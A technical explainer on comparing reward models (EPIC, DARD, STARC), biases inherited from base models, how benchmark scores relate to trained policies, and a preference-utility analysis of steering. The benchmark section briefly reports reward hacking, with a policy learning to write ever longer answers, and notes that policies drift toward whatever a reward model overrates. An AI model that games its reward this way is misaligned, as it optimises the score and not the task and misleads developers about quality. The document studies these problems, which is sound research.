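Two reward models can give the same answers very different scores and still imply the same preferences, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish, adding 10 to the score of every answer doesn't change any predicted preference between them. A comparison of two reward models should ignore such constants.

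This example uses two prompts: a request for a goldfish poem, with answers A, B and C, and a question about tax, with answers D, E and F. Six invented reward models score the answers as follows.

| Answer | Baseline | Shifted | Tripled | Uneven | Swapped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 12 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11.4 | 10 |
| Poem B | 11 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11.6 | 11 |
| Poem C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
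| Tax D | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Tax E | 1 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax F | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Baseline and Shifted have the same margin for every pair of answers to the same prompt, but their raw scores correlate at −0.95 because Baseline scores the poems higher and Shifted scores the tax answers higher. Reversed ranks every pair in the opposite order to Baseline, but its raw scores correlate with Baseline's at +0.95 because both models score the poems higher. When the prompt constants are larger than the margins, a raw correlation mostly measures whether the constants agree.

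Subtracting each prompt's average score solves the problem. Baseline and Shifted both become 1, 0 and −1 for each prompt, and Reversed becomes −1, 0 and 1.

### Four measures on the same scores

Suppose Baseline's margins equal the human log-odds, so people prefer A to B and B to C with log-odds of 1, and likewise for the tax answers. The table compares each other model with Baseline.

| Model | Raw correlation | Same winner | Rank correlation | Margin correlation | Log-odds difference |
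|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | −0.95 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tripled | 0.16 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uneven | −0.35 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Swapped | 1.00 | 1 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Reversed | 0.95 | 0 of 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.33 |

"Same winner" counts the prompts for which both models give the highest score to the same answer. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, calculated within each prompt and then averaged. The margin correlation includes each pair of answers in both orders, so it does not depend on which answer comes first. Here it equals the correlation between the two models' scores after subtracting each prompt's average score.

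To compute the log-odds difference, a researcher multiplies each model's margins by the slope that best fits the same human votes, then averages the absolute differences from Baseline over the six pairs. The slope is 1 for Baseline, 0.33 for Tripled, 0.43 for Uneven and 0.93 for Swapped. The slope must not be negative, because an unrestricted fit would give Reversed a slope of −1, which would flip its preferences and make it look identical to Baseline.

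Uneven is closer to Baseline on measures based on order, while Swapped is closer on measures based on the size of the margins. Uneven puts every answer in the right order but gives the tax answers margins three times as large as those for the poems. Swapped scores poem B slightly above poem A but has the right margins for the tax answers.

Fitting the slopes also hides a difference that can matter in training. Without the fit, Tripled's log-odds differ from Baseline's by 2.67 on average. A researcher should therefore report the slope as well as the fitted difference.

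The agreement rate between two reward models needs a baseline, such as the rate expected if their errors were independent. If each model matches the human majority on 80% of pairs, that baseline is 68%. A higher rate suggests that the models share errors or that the same pairs are difficult for both.

### EPIC and the removal of constants

Researchers on control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot, met the same problem earlier. A reward function in these tasks scores each step, and "potential shaping" changes the scores without changing the best policy:

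new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ assigns an arbitrary number to every state, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the rewards are added up over a long run, almost all the Φ terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which no action can change. If the prompt is the starting state and a complete answer is a single step that ends the task, shaping subtracts the same number from the reward of every answer to that prompt.

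Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to remove shaping before comparing two reward functions. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers the first term by Φ(s), it also lowers R(s, A, S′) by Φ(s), and subtracting that average restores the loss. The other terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and any overall constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

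distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. It is based on correlation, so it ignores the scale of the rewards. Gleave and colleagues also tried correlating the total rewards of whole runs. They found that when the starting state varied, shaping could move this correlation to almost any value, as prompt constants do in the example.

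EPIC limits regret, here the reward lost, as measured by one function, by following the policy that is best for the other. The limit is

16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × distance

‖R‖ is the overall size of the first function's rewards. K is large if either optimal policy often takes steps that are rare in the data used to calculate the distance. The limit is loose because, if all rewards have the same magnitude, it is lower than the largest possible loss only when the distance is below 1/(8K), which is at most 0.125.

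In experiments, EPIC was more useful than the limit suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned several reward functions for a maze and trained new policies on each one. The table gives the policies' average return under the true reward, in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. Higher returns are better.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from true reward | Original maze | Altered maze |
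|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The distances in the table come from random movements, which rarely reach the false goal. When the data also included an expert's movements, the distance for Mirage rose to 0.40. A chatbot's reward model could have the same flaw if it overrates a kind of answer that no test prompt elicits but that the chatbot would learn to give during training.

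### DARD and STARC

EPIC draws the states before and after a step independently, so it needs rewards for impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such steps may do no harm when the reward function is hand-written, but a learned one can give arbitrary scores to steps unlike its training data. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly occur. Like EPIC, it removes the effects of shaping and scale.

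In a simulated robot-arm task, the EPIC distance from the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned from reward labels (0.182), but the policies trained on them had returns of 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but this small difference barely reflected the large difference in return. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is unreliable when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, because it then mostly compares noise. They did not prove a bound on regret.

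*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes one more irrelevant difference. If an action leads to a coin toss, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average as a reward of 5 for either, so replacing one with the other does not change any policy's average reward. STARC removes such differences along with shaping, divides each adjusted reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results.

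A STARC distance of zero means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For other values, the distance sets upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. A small distance therefore guarantees that this regret is small, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies would cause large regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no upper limit of this kind. EPIC's own limit grows with ‖R‖, which shaping can increase without changing the range between policies.

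Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Distance estimates were less reliable in a continuous robot-arm task. The estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order.

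Some versions of STARC halve the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a value near 0.5 means two rewards are unrelated. With straight-line distance, however, unrelated rewards would score √2/2, or about 0.71, as they do in EPIC.

### What carries over to language models

All three papers tested their distances on control tasks, but the adjustment is easy to apply to chatbots. If a complete answer counts as one step, nothing random happens after the policy writes it, so STARC's extra adjustment has no effect and shaping only adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt. In this setting, EPIC, DARD and STARC all subtract each prompt's average score, remove one overall scale and compare what remains, though they may still weight the answers differently or use different measures of size.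 In the example, the EPIC formula gives distances from Baseline of 0 for Shifted and Tripled, 0.22 for Swapped, 0.23 for Uneven and 1 for Reversed.

The limits on regret are much less useful. Without a penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. If the comparison data contain that answer once in a million samples, K is at least a million, so EPIC's limit is uninformative. STARC's limit applies to every policy, but estimating the distance accurately would require rewards for a very large number of possible texts.

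The distances also measure the order of policies across prompts, which can be wrong even when a model puts the answers to each prompt in the right order. Suppose one policy writes poem A and tax answer E, and another writes poem C and tax answer D. Leaving out the constants, Baseline ranks the first policy higher, with totals of 3 and 2, while Uneven ranks the second higher, with totals of 5 and 6. Under both models, the best policy writes A and D. The difference in ranking matters when a policy cannot improve on one kind of prompt without getting worse on another.

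### Ten reward models built on Llama and Gemma

The base language model can have a lasting effect on a reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2.

The study builds on exhaustive token search, which Christian and other researchers introduced in 2025. In this method, a reward model receives a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in the vocabulary as the answer. In the 2025 results, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked tokens. One developer had trained reward models on both Gemma and Llama with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variations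 of "Freedom".

For the main test in 2026, Christian and colleagues scored words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary lists words about agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the median rank of each category. Ranks remove both the prompt constant and the scale, so they allow comparisons between models whose raw scores cannot be compared directly, but they do not show how far apart the scores of two adjacent words are.

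When prompted for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, which means the two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the results followed bell curves of equal width, a random result from the higher family would be higher than a random result from the lower family about 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5.

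The ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. Both families therefore favoured communion among their top tokens, but the Llama models did so less strongly.

The second dictionary covers five moral themes. When the prompts asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt. If these rankings reflected how the models value what the words stand for, they would probably have reversed too, so they may instead reflect a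 preference for the words themselves.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the language models assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split as the reward models. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it predates any training on preferences.

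They also compared the two language models over the whole shared vocabulary. The implicit reward, which depends on the log-ratio of the two probabilities, can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted the log-ratio by the average probability:

weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the first model's probability for a token and q is the second's. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a hundred million, the plain log-ratio is 9.2, but the weighted one is almost zero. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the plain log-ratio falls to 1.39 and the weighted one rises to 0.35. To check the measure, the researchers retrained Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. Those words received the ten highest weighted scores when the test used the same prompt format as the retraining.

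With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark for bold text scored lower. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The weighted score, which is not itself log-odds, depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, so part of the growth could come from larger models being more certain of a single answer.

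### Training on identical data

The ten existing reward models also differed in their training data and methods. To isolate the effect of the base model, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and the same settings and preference data. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another.

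With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. The Gemma model raised its scores for some agency words, such as "choice", while the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". In the other dataset, larger samples left smaller gaps, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference.

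More training data did not always remove the difference. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 comparisons. Existing Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed markedly. However, their developers had added a term to the loss to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

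The training runs are the strongest evidence in the study because they rule out differences in preference data as the explanation. They cover small models from 2024, so the number of comparisons needed may differ for current models.

### What one-word answers can show

If answers are limited to one word, a researcher can score every candidate, so the results do not depend on which answers were sampled. One-word answers also largely avoid the factual errors and differences in length and formatting that complicate comparisons of longer answers. The method can therefore reveal a difference between two reward models that have similar accuracy on a benchmark.

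Comparing scores for one-word answers cannot show that the difference between reward models affects ordinary answers. Reward models mostly learn from long replies, so a one-word answer such as "Freedom" is unlike their training data, and a preference for that word may not affect the choice between two explanations of a tax rule. Christian and colleagues point to the 2025 work, in which a search for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens found similar patterns, but most chatbot replies are far longer than nine tokens.

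The study also did not ask people to rank the words, so it shows that the two families differ, but not which is closer to human preferences. Without a fitted scale, ranks cannot be converted into log-odds, so they do not show how strongly a policy trained on these rewards would lean one way or the other.

### When order is enough

Reward models are commonly used for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. The developer would keep poem A and tax answer D when using Baseline, Shifted, Tripled or Uneven, but would keep poem B when using Swapped.

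The size of the margins also affects training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the optimal policy weights each answer by e^(score/β). Suppose that β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write each of the three poems. The optimal policy writes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9% with Baseline's scores, and 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% with Tripled's.

Tripled with β = 3 gives the same policy as Baseline with β = 1, but no value of β makes Uneven equivalent to Baseline, because tuning β does not change the relative sizes of the margins. With β = 1, Uneven leads to the best poem 67% of the time and the best tax answer 95% of the time. A larger β would lower both percentages.

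Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is sufficient but not necessary, because it also predicts probabilities, which may be harder. Order consistency is enough for best-of-n sampling but not for penalised training, where Baseline and Uneven have the same order within each prompt but different optimal policies.

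Their condition is also stricter than best-of-n sampling requires. It applies to any two answers, including answers to different prompts, so Baseline and Shifted violate it. Best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, so it is enough for two reward models to rank the answers within each prompt in the same order.

Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the annotations also tends to follow the order of the true reward. The theorem requires agreement above 85%, which is only possible with unusually clean data. On the four pairs used earlier to illustrate human disagreement, even a model that ranked the answers perfectly would match only 73.75% of individual votes, so it would not meet the theorem's condition.

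### The 12,000 runs

As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to label each answer separately as a winner or a loser, and used its log-odds as the score. If the classifier labels both answers in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so ranking errors cannot be more common than the two kinds of labelling error combined. The score reflects an answer's chance of beating a typical rival rather than its margin over a particular one. Because the classifier does not need pairs, developers can train it with standard machine-learning tools.

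The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two datasets and different amounts of data and noise. Existing reward models annotated the data instead of humans, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The researchers tested each newly trained reward model with best-of-500 sampling, in which it picked one of 500 answers and the reward model that had supplied the annotations evaluated the pick.

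The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, and continued to do so as the data grew from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. But the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the annotations were wrong. This pattern would make sense if predicting exact margins helps only when the data are clean.

Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the results. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, so that same-prompt comparisons carried little information. This method would probably be harder to use with people than with the simulated annotators, because people may find it strange to compare answers to different prompts.

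These results concern only how the reward models rank answers, because best-of-500 sampling ignores the margins between scores. The researchers did not use penalised training, which they considered too expensive to repeat for every set-up. The results support using classifiers trained on noisy annotations to select answers, but they give no evidence that training policies on the classifiers' scores would produce better policies.

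### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Most benchmarks also measure order. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but they describe the scores only as a helpful signal for training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One would expect this difference if training depends on more than order.

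One of the benchmark's six parts tests the size of margins. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise, training might teach a chatbot always to say "red". The ranking on this part can differ from the overall ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored higher overall than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (78.4 against 76.5) but lower on these questions (72.9 against 86.2).

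The best reward model also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that training can go much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages of language model, so they warn against simply choosing the reward model with the top benchmark score. The inherited leanings that Christian and colleagues measured might contribute to this effect, but neither study tested this.

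*R-Align* (2026) compares two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, so lineage may have played a part here too. The comparison shows that judges with similar benchmark scores can produce policies that perform very differently, but a single pair of judges cannot show how often this happens.

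*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder version of the same problem. Scores on the original RewardBench broadly tracked the quality of the reward models, but a higher score did not always produce a better policy, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote longer and longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the larger model was also about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition, although the choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1%.

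Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with the results of both best-of-n sampling and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do. That claim comes from the benchmark's own developers and concerns personalised answers.

Even a large fixed benchmark can miss errors that matter in training, because existing models wrote its answers before training began, and training steers the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. In the maze, a distance calculated from random movements missed the false goal for the same reason. A developer choosing between two reward models can reduce this risk by training a small policy on each and asking people to compare the policies' answers.

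## Separating preference from task validity in steered language models

Training against a reward model is one way to change what a language model writes. Steering is more direct. Developers choose a concept, such as enthusiasm, and adjust the model's internal activations or some of its weights so that the concept appears more often. If the adjustment is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. A model steered hard towards praise may respond to a request for a restaurant review with a string of happy words. Someone who only counts favourable reviews cannot tell a model that does not lean towards praise from one that can no longer write a review. Xu and colleagues designed their preference-utility analysis, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, to separate these two failures.

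### How steering works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activation h. The simplest form of steering adds a fixed list v, the steering vector, multiplied by a strength m:

new activation = h + m·v

To find v, a developer can average the model's activations on texts that show the concept, do the same for texts that show its opposite, and subtract the second average from the first. A positive m then strengthens the concept, and a negative m strengthens its opposite.

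Xu and colleagues point out that two ways of retraining a model have the same structure. Many parts of a model compute Wh + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. Adding m·v is equivalent to changing b. A local weight update changes both W and b in one part of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes W using two much smaller grids, so there are fewer numbers to train. Multiplying the learned change by m lets a developer vary the strength of any of these interventions after training.

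### Deriving the two log-odds

For each prompt, the researchers take one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, and calculate the probability that the model writes each complete text. They assume that each probability is the product of two factors:

P(positive answer) = V × q

P(negative answer) = V × (1 − q)

V is the chance that the model gives a valid answer, and q is its leaning towards the concept. Dividing the first equation by the second removes V, so the preference log-odds are

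ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[P(positive answer)/P(negative answer)]

Adding the equations eliminates q, so V is the sum of the two probabilities. The task-utility log-odds are ln[V/(1 − V)]. V is a property of the pair of answers, unlike the latent utility in models of choice, which is assigned to each answer.

| | Positive answer | Negative answer | Preference log-odds | Task-utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
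| Before steering | 0.03 | 0.01 | ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 | ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18 |
| After steering | 0.009 | 0.001 | ln(0.009/0.001) = 2.20 | ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 |

In this example, steering raises the leaning from 75% to 90% and lowers V from 4% to 1%. The positive answer becomes less probable, so someone who tracked only that probability would conclude that steering had pushed the model away from the concept.

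### The earlier linear result

The analysis builds on work by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), who argued in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that the log-odds for a concept should change linearly with steering strength. If those log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's components, adding a steering vector v with strength m changes them by m times a constant that is the same for every prompt.

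They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B by asking whether it would say various statements, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. The statements came from five datasets about personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. The researchers also placed up to 128 examples of answers in the persona's character in the prompt, and modelled both influences together:

log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + g·N^r

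N is the number of examples, and r is less than 1 because each further example adds less. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which examples add evidence for the persona and steering changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before the model sees any examples. If b is −4, g is 1 and r is 0.5, the unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, but steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 4.

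For each persona, the researchers fitted the formula's four parameters to 725 average probabilities. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The fits covered 29 of the 33 strengths tested, and the linear relationship held only within a limited range. At the largest strengths, the model's answers returned to chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

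### The preference and task-utility curves

Xu and colleagues extended the measurements to stronger steering and the other forms of intervention. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each at the layer where Bigelow and colleagues had found the largest effect. The three datasets were the psychopathy questions, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

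They trained one version of each form of intervention with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates example answers, and another with RePS, a preference-based objective. They also tested the difference-of-means vector, which needs no training. This made seven methods and 42 combinations of method, model and dataset.

The curves of preference log-odds were typically straight near m = 0, as in the earlier work, then bent and finally flattened as steering grew stronger. The task-utility log-odds were generally highest near m = 0, fell in both directions and eventually levelled off. In some cases, slight steering raised them above the unsteered model's level.

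The proposed explanation is that activations in ordinary use stay close to a limited region, the "activation manifold", and that later layers can reliably process only activations near it. Weak steering moves an activation within or near the region, while strong steering pushes it out. Xu and colleagues represent the damage with a factor between 0 and 1:

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−k)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region, L sets how far steering can go before the damage becomes serious, and k sets how quickly the damage then grows. Each has one value for positive m and another for negative m. The two curves are

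preference log-odds = (a·m + d)·D(m) + b

task-utility log-odds = d′·D(m) + b′

The preference curve has nine free parameters and the task-utility curve has eight. Requiring the two halves of each curve to meet at m = 0 removes one from each.

R², the share of variation the fits explain, was above 0.95 in most settings for preference and typically above 0.97 for task utility. But the formula is flexible enough to fit well even if the explanation is wrong. At large m, for example, the product a·m·D(m) varies in proportion to m^(1−2k), so the same formula can describe a curve that levels off (k = ½), falls back to zero (k > ½) or keeps rising (k < ½).

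As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to the training prompts and used them unchanged to predict results on the test prompts. The table gives the range of R² for preference across both models and all training methods.

| Form of intervention | Psychopathy | Power-seeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | −0.14 to 0.98 | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| LoRA | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.56 to 0.74 |
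| Local weights | 0.96 to 0.99 | −0.32 to 0.98 | −12.03 to −1.16 |

R² was negative in 9 of the 42 combinations for preference and in 3 for task utility, meaning that the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the test average. When the researchers refitted the curves to the test prompts, R² was again above 0.95 for most methods. The general shape therefore recurs, but its height and width often have to be re-estimated for new prompts. The AxBench test set has only eight prompts per concept, which may account for some of the failures.

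### SPLIT

The researchers also used the analysis to design a training method, SPLIT. If L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the positive and negative answers, meaning minus the logarithm of each probability, its loss is

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects task utility. The difference L₋ − L₊ equals the preference log-odds, and the last term penalises the model when the log-odds are below a target, θ. The weights λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the balance between the terms.

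In the numerical example, the losses before steering are 3.51 and 4.61, and afterwards they are 4.71 and 6.91. If θ is 2 and both λ weights are 1, steering removes a penalty of 0.90γ but adds 3.51 to the other terms. SPLIT would favour that change only if γ were above 3.9. With a smaller γ, it would favour a change that lowered the two probabilities less.

Xu and colleagues state that SPLIT consistently scores higher than the other methods across all three forms of intervention. Their results mostly support this. SPLIT had the best or joint best score in 22 of 24 comparisons, including the highest power-seeking and AxBench concept scores in every setting. The two exceptions are in the AxBench harmonic mean, the measure that best reflects the method's purpose. The language model GPT-4.1-mini scored each AxBench answer from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the harmonic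 mean of these scores is low if any one of them is low.

| Model | Form of intervention | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Local weights | 1.6362 | 1.6225 |
| Gemma | LoRA | 1.6525 | 1.6412 |
| Gemma | Vector | 1.5550 | 1.6475 |
| Qwen | Local weights | 1.4163 | 1.4325 |
| Qwen | LoRA | 1.4013 | 1.6362 |
| Qwen | Vector | 1.6412 | 1.6500 |

On Gemma, SPLIT has a lower harmonic mean than RePS for two of the three forms, despite a higher concept score. Its answers were probably slightly less fluent or followed instructions slightly less well, which is the kind of decline that SPLIT is supposed to limit.

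Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Each average comes from 80 test answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the standard error of a difference between two independent averages is about 0.08. The two shortfalls (0.014 and 0.011) and two of the gains on Qwen (0.016 and 0.009) are well below that. Only the gain of 0.235 for LoRA on Qwen is clearly larger than the likely noise. The appendix's description of the improvements as "reliable, albeit sometimes incremental" fits the data better than the main text's claim.

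### Valid answers outside the pair

Before steering, the two answers in the numerical example account for 4% of the model's probability. The other 96% counts as failure in the formula, although nearly all of it might belong to valid restaurant reviews. V is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a valid answer, and it can fall when steering moves probability from the chosen pair to other valid answers.

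A theoretical result suggests that this should be common. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate group of tokens and steering uses a difference-of-means vector. They proved that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most individual tokens rises and then falls, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising.

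The next table applies their model to an invented case in which a one-word review can be "good", "bad" or "superb", all valid. Each unit of steering multiplies the odds of "good" over "bad" by e and the odds of "superb" over "bad" by e². The experimenter has chosen "good" and "bad" as the pair to compare.

| Steering strength | "Good" | "Bad" | "Superb" | Preference log-odds | Task-utility log-odds |
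|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.02 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 1.02 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 69% | 3% | 28% | 3.02 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.03% | 89% | 6.02 | −2.09 |

The task-utility log-odds fall by 6.7, although every answer is still valid. A decline in the experiments could likewise come from a change of wording. Strong steering also damages text, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues and others have observed, but the measure cannot separate the two effects. The problem is smallest for the psychopathy questions, where "Yes" and "No" cover almost every valid answer.

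### Whether leaning and validity are independent

Any two probabilities satisfy the factorisation, because setting V to their sum and q to the positive answer's share reproduces both. A single pair therefore cannot contradict the assumption that leaning and validity are independent, but the assumption matters for interpreting the results.

Suppose the model's chance of writing a valid answer is V₊ for praise and V₋ for criticism. The measured preference log-odds then equal the true leaning plus ln(V₊/V₋). If steering halves the model's chance of writing valid criticism and changes nothing else, the measured preference rises by 0.69, which a reader would mistake for a stronger leaning.

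The formula for the task-utility curve also assumes that the steering vector does not point towards or away from good task performance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a possible violation of this assumption among its hypotheses for why steering fails: the direction for a concept may be entangled with other features, so steering changes those too. For example, a vector for enthusiasm might also make answers shorter, and whether the shorter answers were still valid would depend on the prompt.

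### Long answers and averaged losses

If two answers each have 50 tokens, and every token has a probability of one half, V is about 2 in a quadrillion and the task-utility log-odds are about −34. When V is this small, 1 − V is almost 1, so the formula reduces to ln V, which measures how predictable the two texts are. It is also very sensitive to length. Lowering every token's probability by 1% reduces the task-utility log-odds by about 0.5 for 50-token answers and about 5 for 500-token answers.

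The appendix defines each loss as a sum over the answer's tokens. It also allows the mean loss per token when the two answers differ in length, but does not specify which results used the mean. Averaging makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but neither formula holds for averaged losses.

Taking e to the power of minus the mean loss gives the typical probability of one token, and two such values can add up to more than 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, V is 1.1 and the task-utility log-odds would be the logarithm of a negative number. Values of 0.50 and 0.49 give log-odds of 4.60, and raising either by 0.01 makes the result infinite. The formula is therefore most likely to fail when the model predicts both answers well.

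The preference formula requires V to cancel. When log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, V cancels only if both answers have the same length. Suppose ln V is −40 and the positive and negative answers have 20 and 25 tokens. Dividing by length leaves −2.0 for the positive answer and −1.6 for the negative one, which lowers the measured preference by 0.4. If steering reduces ln V to −60, the error grows to 0.6, so the measured preference falls by another 0.2 even though the underlying preference is the same.

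### What human ratings would need to show

Neither preference log-odds nor utility has been checked against people's judgements. The experimenter fixes the pairs of texts in advance, so the log-odds are computed on texts that the steered model may never write. GPT-4.1-mini scored the open-ended outputs, and a judge model can be biased.

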